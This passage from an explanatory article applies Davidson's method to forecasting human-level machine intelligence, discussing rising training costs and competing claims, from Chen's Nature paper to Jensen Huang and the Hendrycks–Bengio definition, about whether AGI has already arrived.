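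Developers reached $1 billion training runs about a decade sooner than Davidson's central assumption. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that companies were already training models that cost about $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. Epoch had also found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year, which implies more than $1 billion for the largest run of 2026.

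His high assumption was $100 billion by 2036. The chance of HLMI by then, averaged over his four ways of counting computing power, is 11% if spending reaches only $100 million and 20% if it reaches $100 billion. Someone who had known in 2021 how fast spending would grow should have preferred a figure towards the top of that range. But faster spending also means that developers have already used up more of the opportunities to build HLMI. If none succeeded, the remaining chance by 2036 is less than 20%.

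### Has somebody already reached the goal?

The formula needs a yes or no for every year. The answer was easy to give in 2020 but has since become disputed.

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They defined general intelligence as having enough breadth and depth of ability, judged by what individual people can do. By this standard a machine may make mistakes and lack some skills, as every person does. The following month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he thought AGI had been achieved. His interviewer had defined it as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and Huang pointed out that the company would not have to last.

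Others set the bar higher. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues defined AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divided this into ten areas of mental ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall and almost zero on storing new long-term memories, though OpenAI has released stronger models since. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as doing most economically valuable work at or above human level. In early 2026 they described it as still to come, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years.

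The definition used here is stricter than Chen's because it requires a machine to perform virtually every cognitive task at a cost no higher than a person's. Survey forecasts can differ widely between such definitions. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

Suppose a forecaster accepts that HLMI arrived in 2026. That would be consistent with Davidson's method, which gave it a 19% chance of arriving within 70 years of the Dartmouth workshop. But it would be only weak evidence about which start date is right. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 for both start dates, and given that nobody had built HLMI by the end of 1956, arrival in 2026 is only about 1.2 times as likely when counting from 1956 as when counting from 1840.

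If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that existing systems already qualify as human-level, the forecast for the end of 2036 rises from 2.6% to 12.4% counting from 1956, and from 2.0% to 11.8% counting from 1840. Most of each figure then comes from doubt about what counts as human-level, which the forecaster can reduce only by choosing a stricter test before starting to count.
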